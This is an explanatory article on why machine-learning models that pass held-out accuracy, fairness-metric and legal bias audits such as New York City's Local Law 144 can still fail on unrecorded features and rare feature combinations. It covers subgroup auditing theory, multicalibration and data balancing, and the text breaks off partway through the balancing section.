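# Why learned systems fail on unusual data after passing statistical and fairness tests

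## What standard tests of data and models measure

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.87 over all patients but 0.77 over patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model did worse on patients who had not been treated, and they needed it most because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

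Machine learning builds software from examples instead of written rules. Its dominant form, deep learning, uses networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Hospitals, banks and employers use these networks to read scans, assess loans and rank job applicants. Before release, developers usually run a standard audit, in which they measure accuracy on examples kept out of training, count the cases in each class and each group of people, and compare the model's decisions between groups. A system can pass all of these checks and still err systematically on one kind of case, because of what each check measures and which cases it covers.

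### Fitting a model and testing it

A developer starts with labelled examples, which are inputs such as X-rays, each paired with the correct answer, called its label. The model is a function that turns an input into an answer or a score, and its adjustable numbers are its parameters. Training software runs the model on a batch of examples, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Because the parameters are adjusted only to reduce the loss, the model can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers it, even if a radiologist would not accept that pattern as evidence.

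A large model can memorise its training examples, so a good score on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore set aside part of the data before training, called the held-out test set, and score the finished model on it. As in an opinion poll, if the test cases are a random sample from some population, accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy on the whole population, with a margin of error that depends on the sample's size. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 test cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the population is about 88% to 92%.

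A distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs and their correct answers occur together in some setting. A held-out test set comes from the same distribution as the training data, so its score estimates performance only on that distribution. If the original sample left some people out, the held-out part leaves them out too, which is why Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017) warn in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* that this kind of validation will fail to reveal sampling bias.

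Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide poor performance on a subgroup (any subset of cases that share some features), even when the test set represents the right population. Suppose one subgroup makes up 5% of the test set, and the model gets half of those cases right and 97% of the others. Its overall accuracy is just under 95%. At a clinic where the subgroup makes up 40% of patients, the same model would be right only 78% of the time. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, would have shown the weakness, since it is 50% in both places. But someone has to define the subgroups and label the test cases before anyone can compute it.

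Medical studies often report the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the measure used in the pneumothorax example. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. It is convenient because it does not depend on where a hospital sets the threshold for raising an alarm. But when several kinds of positive case are compared with the same negatives, the overall AUC is the average of their separate AUCs, weighted by how common each kind is. A model with an AUC of 0.95 on nine tenths of the positives and 0.65 on the remaining tenth has an overall AUC of 0.92.

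### When the distribution changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a model was trained on and that of the data it is used on. If X is the input and Y is the correct answer, their joint probability P(X, Y) can be factored as P(X) · P(Y | X) or as P(Y) · P(X | Y). The three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a hospital opens a children's ward, and a model trained on images of adult chests begins to receive images of children's chests. The correct reading of any given image has not changed. The shift would not harm a model that had learned P(Y | X) perfectly for every input, but real models learn it well only where they had plenty of examples.

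Label shift is a change in P(Y), the share of examples in each class, while the examples within each class look the same as before. During an epidemic, the proportion of X-rays that show pneumonia might triple. A score that used to correspond to a one-in-ten chance of pneumonia would then correspond to a much higher chance, and a threshold chosen for the old rate would no longer be appropriate.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same input now calls for a different answer. This could have happened in a case that Barocas and colleagues quote. A model for predicting complications in pneumonia patients worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care. If doctors had followed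 the advice, these patients would no longer have received intensive care, and the same patient record would have begun to predict a bad outcome.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

The asthma model had picked up a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but can break elsewhere. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give the simpler example of a system that calls any canine in the snow a wolf and any canine on grass a dog. Such a decision rule is a shortcut, because it uses the spurious correlation in place of the intended evidence. A shortcut works within the training distribution, so it lowers the loss and raises the held-out score. It fails on feature configurations (particular combinations of feature values in one input) that break the link, such as a wolf on grass or a collapsed lung with no drain.

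A shortcut can also look like a demographic bias. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models detect pneumothorax unequally well in men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reported that the share of patients with chest drains also differed by sex in the data. The performance gap between men and women was significant on the natural mix of cases (p < 0.001), but not after the cases were balanced by chest drain (p > 0.1). A non-significant result does not prove that the gap is zero, but it suggests that drains account for a large part of the original gap. An auditor who compared only men with women would have missed this main cause. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) guards against the same mistake by drawing an identical grid of findings and labels for every demographic group, so that a difference in case mix cannot look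 like a difference in the model's behaviour.

### Why a model is a black box

One reason people call a model a black box is that they have limited access to it. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* defines black-box access as the ability only to choose inputs and observe outputs. A company protecting its trade secrets may give an outside auditor only this level of access.

The other reason applies even when a developer has full access to the model. The developer can see every parameter of a network and still be unable to tell whether it relies on the edge of the lung or on the plastic tube beside it, because the parameters are numbers with no explanations attached. Barocas and colleagues report that many researchers and practitioners regard all but the simplest models as black boxes in this sense, but they also cite work on models that are both inspectable and as accurate.

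Black-box tests show exactly how an algorithm behaves on each input the auditor tries, but the auditor has to extrapolate to all other inputs. Cen and Alur defend these tests, arguing that they reflect exactly how an algorithm would behave in practice, but they also list the difficulty of forming a global picture of a system's behaviour among the known objections to the method.

### Group fairness metrics

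A group fairness metric measures how a model's decisions or errors differ between named groups of people. Three are widely used. Let Y be the correct answer (1 or 0), Ŷ the model's decision and A the person's group, either a or b.

Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group receive a positive decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so the equation has to hold for both y = 1 and y = 0:

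P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b)

Predictive parity requires that a positive decision be equally reliable in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Take a bank with 100 loan applicants from each group. In group a, 50 would repay; in group b, 20 would. A confusion matrix, which sets decisions against correct answers, might look like this:

| | Group a, would repay | Group a, would default | Group b, would repay | Group b, would default |
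|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Refused | 10 | 40 | 4 | 64 |

The model is right about 80 people in each group. In both groups, the bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, so equalized odds holds. Demographic parity fails because the bank approves 50% of group a and 32% of group b. Predictive parity also fails, because 80% of the approved applicants in group a would repay, compared with 50% in group b.

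Fixing one metric makes another worse. If the bank refuses twelve more of the would-be defaulters in group b, 80% of approved applicants in both groups would repay, but 5% of group b's would-be defaulters would get a loan, compared with 20% of group a's. If the bank approves 50 people in group b to match group a, at most 20 of them would repay.

Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members whose correct answer is 1, and let T and F be the true and false positive rates, which equalized odds makes equal across groups. The share of a group that gets a positive decision is pT + (1 − p)F. This share differs between groups a and b by (p_a − p_b)(T − F), which is zero only if the base rates are equal or if T = F, meaning the decision is unrelated to the correct answer. The odds that a positive decision is correct are [p / (1 − p)] · (T / F). These also differ when the base rates differ,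 unless the model makes no false positives or no true positives. So if each group has members with correct answer 1 and members with correct answer 0, and the model makes some positive decisions in each, all three metrics can hold together only when the base rates are equal. In that case, equalized odds guarantees the other two.

Barocas and colleagues trace results of this kind to papers by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and by Chouldechova. The practical background was a study by the news organisation ProPublica of a risk score used in American courtrooms. The score was equally accurate for black and white defendants, but among defendants who did not reoffend, it was far more likely to rate black defendants as high-risk than white defendants.

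### The bias audit in New York City

Two laws require checks of this kind. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Mayuga (2025), then head of the agency that enforces the law, told the City Council in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* that employers must also publish information about the audit.

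Under New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios. When the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed the rules, it explained that the impact ratio compares each category's selection rate with that of the most selected category. The ratio expresses demographic parity as a fraction. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) compares it with the federal four-fifths rule, which also compares selection rates and conventionally treats a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's rule sets no minimum ratio, so an auditor can find a ratio below 0.8 without anyone being required to act. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who sell audits, express some frustration about this in *What we learned while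 automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

The city had reason to choose the impact ratio, because an employer knows whom it selected but seldom knows who would have done the job well, and the ratio can be calculated without correct answers. This also means that the ratio doesn't measure errors. The loan model above has an impact ratio of 0.64 for group b even though its error rates are identical across groups, and another model could have a ratio of 1 with very unequal error rates.

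For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work at another audit firm, argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison ignores the rest of the score range and so cannot reliably detect bias. For example, half of each of two groups could score above the median, giving a perfect ratio, while everyone in the top tenth comes from one group. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would then interview nobody from the other group.

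The city's rules let an auditor omit from the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided that the published summary gives a justification, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that this exemption is in the implementing rules and not in the statute. In the rules' worked example, which has 2,571 applicants, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, and it is the only one below four-fifths. An auditor could omit it because the group has only 17 applicants, 0.7% of the total. The statistical reason for allowing this is that a single selection can change the ratio of such a small group considerably. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

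The rule permits auditors to omit such groups but doesn't require it, and a reader can rebuild the ratio from the published rates, so Galdon Clavell and González Sendino overstate the problem when they write that the law systematically excludes these groups. Their census figures show that the threshold could affect even people of two or more races in New York City, who fall under 2% once an auditor splits them by sex. People of unknown sex or race are left out entirely, 250 of them in the city's example, and auditors are not allowed to use inferred data to include them, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

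That paper also notes that the rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, suggests that this choice matters. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered there and 49.8% of those hired, with no significant disparity. Yet the auditors found a ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs. An audit under New York's law, which does not apply in Barcelona, would have looked at race as well as sex, but would not have had to look at salary bands or working hours.

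Few New York employers seem to publish audits. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 survey of 391 covered employers, of whom 5% had posted one, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.80. Employers with worse numbers may have chosen not to post them, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about the tools in use. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, predicts more aggressive enforcement by the agency and advises companies to draw up an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

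### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Providers must look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data.

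These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the article only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The regulation also moved the permission to process sensitive personal data for bias detection into a new Article 4a and extended it to more companies. Companies may use such data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient.

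Article 10, as written, covers more than an impact ratio does. Its wording on the setting of use applies directly to distribution shift, and its wording on health and safety is not limited to protected groups. However, it specifies no metric or threshold, and it governs data sets, while a separate article of the Act covers the accuracy and robustness of the finished system. Representative data can also contain a spurious correlation. If most patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain when they are X-rayed, a representative sample of the hospital's images will contain that correlation.

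### What these tests leave unexamined

Held-out scores, group counts, fairness metrics and the two laws leave four things largely unchecked.

- Features that nobody labelled. An auditor can compare only the categories that someone recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes the usual medical practice of splitting test data by recorded attributes as blind to failures that stem from properties of the image signal, which clinical logs omit.
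- Combinations of features. In the city's second worked example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", the impact ratio is 0.82 for women, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. New York requires that particular pairing. It does not require sex with age, or race with a gap in employment.
- The model's own preferences among rules that fit the data. Where drains and collapsed lungs nearly always occur together, a model that detects the lung and a model that detects the drain can earn almost the same score. Counting the cases in the data does not tell an auditor which of the two the training produced.
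- Data from elsewhere. Local Law 144 does not specify where audit data must come from, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect from the population breakdowns in some published audits that the applicants were not New Yorkers. In the city's own first example, the vendor supplies historical data pooled from several employers, so the ratios need not describe the applicants of the employer that relies on them.

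## Theory: combinations of features that group counts miss

Suppose 800 people apply for loans, and the lender records whether each is under 40, self-employed and a homeowner. These three yes/no attributes have eight combinations, with 100 applicants in each. A model refuses exactly the applicants with an odd number of "yes" values.

| Under 40 | Self-employed | Homeowner | Applicants | Refused |
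|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 100 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 100 | 100 |
| no | yes | no | 100 | 100 |
| no | no | yes | 100 | 100 |
| yes | yes | no | 100 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 100 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 100 | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 100 | 100 |

The model refuses 200 of the 400 applicants under 40 and 200 of the 400 older ones, and the split is the same for self-employment and home ownership. It also refuses half of the applicants in every group defined by two attributes. Among the 200 self-employed applicants under 40, for example, it refuses the 100 homeowners and approves the other 100. But within each of the eight combinations of all three attributes, it refuses either everyone or no one. An auditor who checked only single attributes and pairs would calculate an impact ratio of 1 for every group. If half of the applicants in each combination would repay, equalized odds would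 also hold for every attribute and pair.

The same construction works for any number of attributes, k, if the applicants are spread equally over all 2^k combinations. Any group defined by fewer than k attributes leaves at least one attribute free to vary, so each combination in the group has a partner that differs only in that attribute. One of the two has an odd number of "yes" values and the other an even number, so the model refuses exactly half of the group. An auditor could test every group defined by up to k − 1 attributes and find a 50% refusal rate each time.

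Coarse tests give too few equations to determine the refusal rate for every combination of attributes. The example has eight such rates, but the overall rate, the three attributes and the three pairs give only seven independent equations. With 20 attributes, the overall rate, the single attributes and all the pairs give 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 equations for more than a million unknown rates. A model with a milder pattern than the one in the table, refusing 60% of the "odd" applicants and 40% of the "even" ones, would also pass the same tests.

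### More combinations than records

Twenty yes/no features have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A data set of one million records misses at least 48,576 of these combinations, even if no two records are alike. If every combination were equally likely, a random sample of that size would miss about 404,000 on average, and unequal probabilities would raise that average.

Some of the empty cells are harmless because features are correlated and certain combinations never occur. For example, no patient is both newborn and pregnant. But an empty cell looks the same whether the combination is impossible or has not appeared in the data yet.

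Even when a rare combination of features appears in the test data, average accuracy hides the model's failures on it. If only five of 50,000 test cases have the combination and the model gets all five wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. That is much smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.19 percentage points either way for a model with about 95% accuracy on a test of that size.

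Five failures out of five are fairly strong evidence if someone looks at them separately, because a model that failed on half of such cases would fail all five only about 3% of the time. But this reasoning holds only if the auditor picks the subgroup before looking at the errors. Otherwise, anyone could collect five errors from an imperfect model and find something the cases have in common.

### What a clean test run rules out

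Even a test with no failures at all leaves room for a good many in use. Let p be the probability that a model fails on a randomly drawn case. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

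After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system 100 million times, the test result is compatible with up to 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, because 3/n is an upper bound, not an estimate. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

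The calculation also assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the later uses. Even when they do, failures can be concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose one feature configuration occurs once in 100,000 cases and the model always gets it wrong. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 random tests will not include it, while 100 million uses will include it about 1,000 times. An auditor can do better by collecting such cases on purpose, but then n counts only the cases collected, so a hundred correct answers on one subgroup only bound its failure rate at 3%.

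### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a simpler case than the loan example, with only two attributes. Their classifier gives a positive decision only to black men and white women. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, men and women receive positive decisions equally often, and so do black and white people, but black women never receive one. They call this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that an unfair result looks fair, though it can happen without anyone intending it.

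Their remedy is to require fairness across a large class of subgroups, G, which the auditor specifies in advance. G might contain every conjunction of attributes, such as "under 40 and self-employed and not a homeowner". For each subgroup g, let s(g) be its share of the population and d(g) the gap between its rate of positive decisions and the overall rate:

s(g) = P(x in g)

d(g) = |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | x in g)|

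Here x stands for a person's protected attributes and Ŷ for the model's decision, as before. The model satisfies the definition at level γ if s(g) · d(g) ≤ γ for every g in G. A parallel definition for false positives uses only people whose correct answer is 0.

The auditor has to limit G because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, one could otherwise accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the group of people it misclassified. The choice of G can then determine whether a model passes. In the loan example, each full combination has a share of 1/8 and a gap of 1/2, so the product is 0.0625, and an auditor who set γ at 0.05 would catch the model. With 20 attributes under the same rule, a full combination has a product of about 0.0000005 and every coarser conjunction has a product of zero. The model would pass at any practical level of γ, although it refuses everyone in half of the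 combinations. If G also contained the group "applicants with an odd number of yes values", that group's product would be 0.25 and the auditor would catch the model.

Multiplying by the group's share is statistically necessary, because nobody can estimate the refusal rate of a group with no members in the data. It also explains how Kearns and colleagues can estimate 2^k group quantities, each to within ε, from a sample whose size grows only as k/ε², which seems to conflict with the cell counts above. The chance of a large sampling error falls exponentially with the number of records, so a million simultaneous estimates need only a few times as many records as one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives about 18,000 records for estimating one proportion to within a percentage point with 95% confidence, and about 88,000 for estimating 1,048,576 proportions at once. But each proportion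 here is a share of the whole population, and an average combination of 20 features contains only about 0.0001% of the population, so an error of one percentage point is about 10,000 times the size of the group. An auditor can use a sample of this size to find any sizeable subgroup that the model treats very differently, but can learn almost nothing from it about the tiny ones.

### Why the search for the worst subgroup is hard

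Even with enough records for the sizeable subgroups, the auditor has to find the one with the largest disparity. Checking them one at a time is practical only when there are few attributes. Each attribute in a conjunction can be yes, no or unspecified, so k attributes give 3^k conjunctions, which is about 3.5 billion for 20 attributes and about 4 × 10^28 for 60.

Kearns and colleagues proved that a faster search would also solve weak agnostic learning, a known problem in learning theory. The learner receives labelled examples and a class of rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels clearly better than chance, the learner has to find a rule that also does better than chance, though perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the labels perfectly.

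An audit becomes this problem when the model's decisions serve as the labels and the applicants' attributes as the inputs. A subgroup that the model refuses unusually often then gives a rule for predicting refusals. In the loan example, the rule "refuse applicants who are under 40, not self-employed and not homeowners, and approve everyone else" matches the model's decision for 500 of the 800 applicants, or 62.5%. In general, when the model refuses half of all applicants, a subgroup with an unusually high refusal rate predicts its decisions with accuracy 1/2 + 2 · s(g) · d(g). If the subgroup's refusal rate is unusually low, its complement predicts the decisions with that accuracy. Finding the worst-treated subgroup is therefore the same search as finding the best predictor.

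Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, had already shown how hard that search can be. They proved that when some conjunction matches, say, 99% of the labels, no efficient algorithm can always find one that matches even 51%, unless P = NP. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. The result still holds if the algorithm may answer with a halfspace, a rule that adds up points for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. In an audit, one short description could therefore cover nearly everyone a model refuses, and an efficient search could still miss it.

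An auditor might accept any program that predicts the refusals, not only a conjunction or a points system. Proving that this broader search is hard takes stronger assumptions. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that no NP-hardness results were known for learners that may output any classifier, and relies instead on the assumed difficulty of a problem about random logical formulas. In *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, Tiegel (2022) proves the result for halfspaces from a better-supported assumption, that it is hard to find nearly shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on related assumptions.

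Two mathematical results from the autumn of 2026 bear on these assumptions. In October, OpenAI published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true, needs time exponential in the number of variables. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm is faster than exponential but far from efficient for NP problems in general. The result leaves P versus NP open, so it does not undermine the theorem of Feldman and colleagues.

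The second result concerns lattices. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack, classical or quantum, on mainstream cryptosystems built on lattices without that structure. Other findings in the same release strengthened the theory behind those cryptosystems. The statement also mentions recent classical attacks that use the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, but those too apply to structured lattices. Tiegel's argument uses general lattices, so these attacks don't undermine it. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (November 2026) still describes the learning problem as hard, even for weak learning, when nothing is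 known about the distribution of inputs.

### Multicalibration

Instead of auditing a finished model, developers can train one to be accurate on average over many subgroups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues developed this idea for models that predict probabilities, independently of Kearns and colleagues, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017).

A model is calibrated if about 30% of the people it assigns a 30% probability have the outcome, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In a changed version of the 800-applicant example, those with an odd number of "yes" values never repay and the others always do. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying is then perfectly calibrated overall and within every group defined by one attribute or a pair of attributes, but its prediction is off by 50 percentage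 points for every applicant.

Multicalibration requires approximate calibration within every subgroup in a chosen collection C, including subgroups that overlap. If C contains conjunctions of three attributes, the constant prediction of 50% fails because it is far off in each of the eight combinations. The training method repeatedly looks for a subgroup and a predicted value where the average prediction differs from the average outcome by more than a tolerance α, then shifts those predictions to remove the gap. Each shift lowers the squared error, so the process must stop, and multicalibration reduces accuracy little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any set of existing predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared error less than 6α above that of the best one in the set.

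The guarantee covers only subgroups that make up at least some minimum share s of the population and that a simple computation can identify from the recorded data. The number of labelled examples needed is proportional to at most

log|C| / (α^5.5 · s^1.5)

where |C| is the number of subgroups. Going from a thousand subgroups to a million only doubles the logarithm. Precision is far more expensive. Halving the tolerance multiplies this bound by about 45, and halving the minimum share multiplies it by about 2.8.

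Later work has reduced the number of examples needed for a given precision. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ examples are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, up to logarithmic factors. Here ε is the error in the worst subgroup, again weighted by the subgroup's share of the population. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε² examples. Since a subgroup with 1% of the population can contribute at most 0.01 to this error, a useful guarantee for it requires ε to be much smaller than 0.01. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, multicalibration needs a billion examples and ordinary calibration needs a million.

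The lower bound applies when the collection of subgroups may grow as ε shrinks. For a fixed collection, the number of samples needed again scales as 1/ε², because one can divide the population into cells according to which subgroups each person belongs to and estimate the average outcome in every cell. But the cell-counting problem returns, because the number of samples is also multiplied by the number of cells, which can reach 2^|C| for |C| subgroups, or 1,048,576 for 20 overlapping subgroups. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), which covers a broader family of predictions, gives a bound in which the number of subgroups adds a term proportional to log|C| / ε² instead of multiplying the number of samples needed for precision.

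The computational obstacle remains, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning over the same collection, which is the problem auditors face. They also acknowledge that the guarantee can be empty when the data are poor. A lender may have made too few loans in a community to learn anything detailed about it, or may have recorded nothing that distinguishes the community's creditworthy members from the rest. Like a score on held-out data, the guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the examples.

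### From the worst case to real models

The hardness theorems show that difficult data sets exist. Feldman and colleagues built their data sets from an abstract labelling problem, and there is no particular reason to expect loan applications or hospital records to resemble them. The difficulty of learning depends heavily on how the data is distributed. For halfspaces, *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* cites efficient algorithms with near-optimal error on bell-shaped and similar distributions, although Tiegel shows that even there the running time rises steeply as the required precision increases.

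Kearns and colleagues note that the equivalence in their theorem holds for each data set separately, so a method that can learn the model's decisions on a given data set can also audit the model there. This helps in practice because ordinary learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. They tested the approach on a data set about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. Their program alternates between adjusting the classifier and searching for the subgroup with the largest disparity, using simple regression for both. It produced classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across all the subgroups that a halfspace over those attributes can define, at an error rate that was still useful. This result is encouraging for software that searches for failing subgroups. Anyone can confirm a disparity the search finds by counting, but a search that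 finds none may have missed one.

With 20 yes/no features, a computer can go through all 3.5 billion conjunctions, and the number of records limits the auditor long before computing time does. No search can test an attribute that nobody recorded, such as an unnoted chest drain.

The odd-even rule is an artificial example of what coarse tests can miss. A network trained on ordinary loan records would be unlikely to learn it unless the correct answers followed the same pattern. Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fair, such as reweighting the training data, often equalised results for single attributes but left substantial disparities for combinations of them.

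## Theory: when balancing the data removes a spurious correlation

A developer who notices that most wolves in the training photographs stand on snow can correct the data before training by joint balancing, which means resampling or reweighting the examples so that the correct answer and a chosen attribute, such as the background, are statistically independent. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model trained on such data stops relying on that attribute. This depends on the causal relationships between the variables, and a model can fail badly even when its training data are exactly balanced.

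### The balanced distribution

With X for the input and Y for the correct answer, as before, let Z be the attribute and P the training distribution. The jointly balanced distribution is

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) · P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

The fraction is a weight. Its numerator is how common a combination of answer and attribute would be if the two were independent, and its denominator is how common the combination actually is. Take 1,000 photographs, 400 of wolves and 600 of dogs, with 400 taken on snow and 600 on grass:

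| | Photographs | Expected if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 320 | 160 | 0.50 |
| Wolf on grass | 80 | 240 | 3.00 |
| Dog on snow | 80 | 240 | 3.00 |
| Dog on grass | 520 | 360 | 0.69 |

In the original data, 80% of the snowy photographs show wolves, compared with 13% of the grassy ones. After weighting, the figure is 40% for both. The rule "snow means wolf" is right for 84% of the original photographs but only 52% of the weighted ones, which is worse than always answering "dog".

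The weights add no new photographs. The 80 photographs of wolves on grass now count as 240, so any oddity among them counts three times. By a standard formula, averages over these 1,000 weighted photographs are about as precise as averages over 565 unweighted ones. If there were no wolves on grass, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) uses the same weights and therefore has to assume that every combination that would occur under independence also occurs in the training data. That assumption soon fails when there are many attributes.

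Balancing only the classes is easier, but it does not make Y and Z independent, and it can make the attribute less balanced. Suppose a dataset has 100 wolves, all photographed on snow, and 300 dogs, 100 of them on snow, so half of the photographs are snowy. If the developer gives wolves and dogs equal total weight, snowy photographs make up two thirds of the weighted data.

### Causal graphs and risk invariance

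A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. The place where a photographer works, for example, affects both the animal and the background:

animal ← place → background

The graph also states how the joint distribution breaks into pieces, because each variable depends directly only on its own causes:

P(place, animal, background) = P(place) · P(animal | place) · P

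The animal and the background are correlated here because they share a cause, and neither affects the other. Schrouff and colleagues call such a correlation purely spurious.

A common effect, or collider, works the other way round: its independent causes become dependent when we look only at cases with the same effect. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. The two faults may be unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that won't start, one with a full tank probably has a flat battery.

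The analysis also assumes that the input splits into three parts. Core features, such as the animal's shape, are causally connected only to the answer. Background features, such as the snow, are connected only to the attribute. Entangled features, such as fur whose colour depends on both species and surroundings, are connected to both.

The goal is a model that works equally well when the correlation changes. A model's risk is its average loss on a distribution, and a model is risk-invariant if its risk is the same on every distribution in a chosen family. Schrouff and colleagues mostly use this family:

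P′(X, Y, Z) = P(X | Y, Z) · P′(Z | Y) · P(Y)

Only P′(Z | Y) can vary. Wolves stay as common as before and wolves on grass look the same, but the share of wolves that are on grass can change. If the correlation in the table reversed, the accuracy of "snow means wolf" would drop from 84% to 16%. Always answering "dog" would still be right 60% of the time, so that rule is risk-invariant but useless. A good model also has to be optimal, meaning that no other model has a lower risk.

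### Where the answer causes the features

To test the theory, Schrouff and colleagues altered images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model had to separate digits below 5 from the rest. They replaced the top of each image with coloured noise, which was red for 95% of the small digits and 10% of the large ones. With U as an unobserved common cause, the graph is

strokes ← digit size ← U → Z → colour

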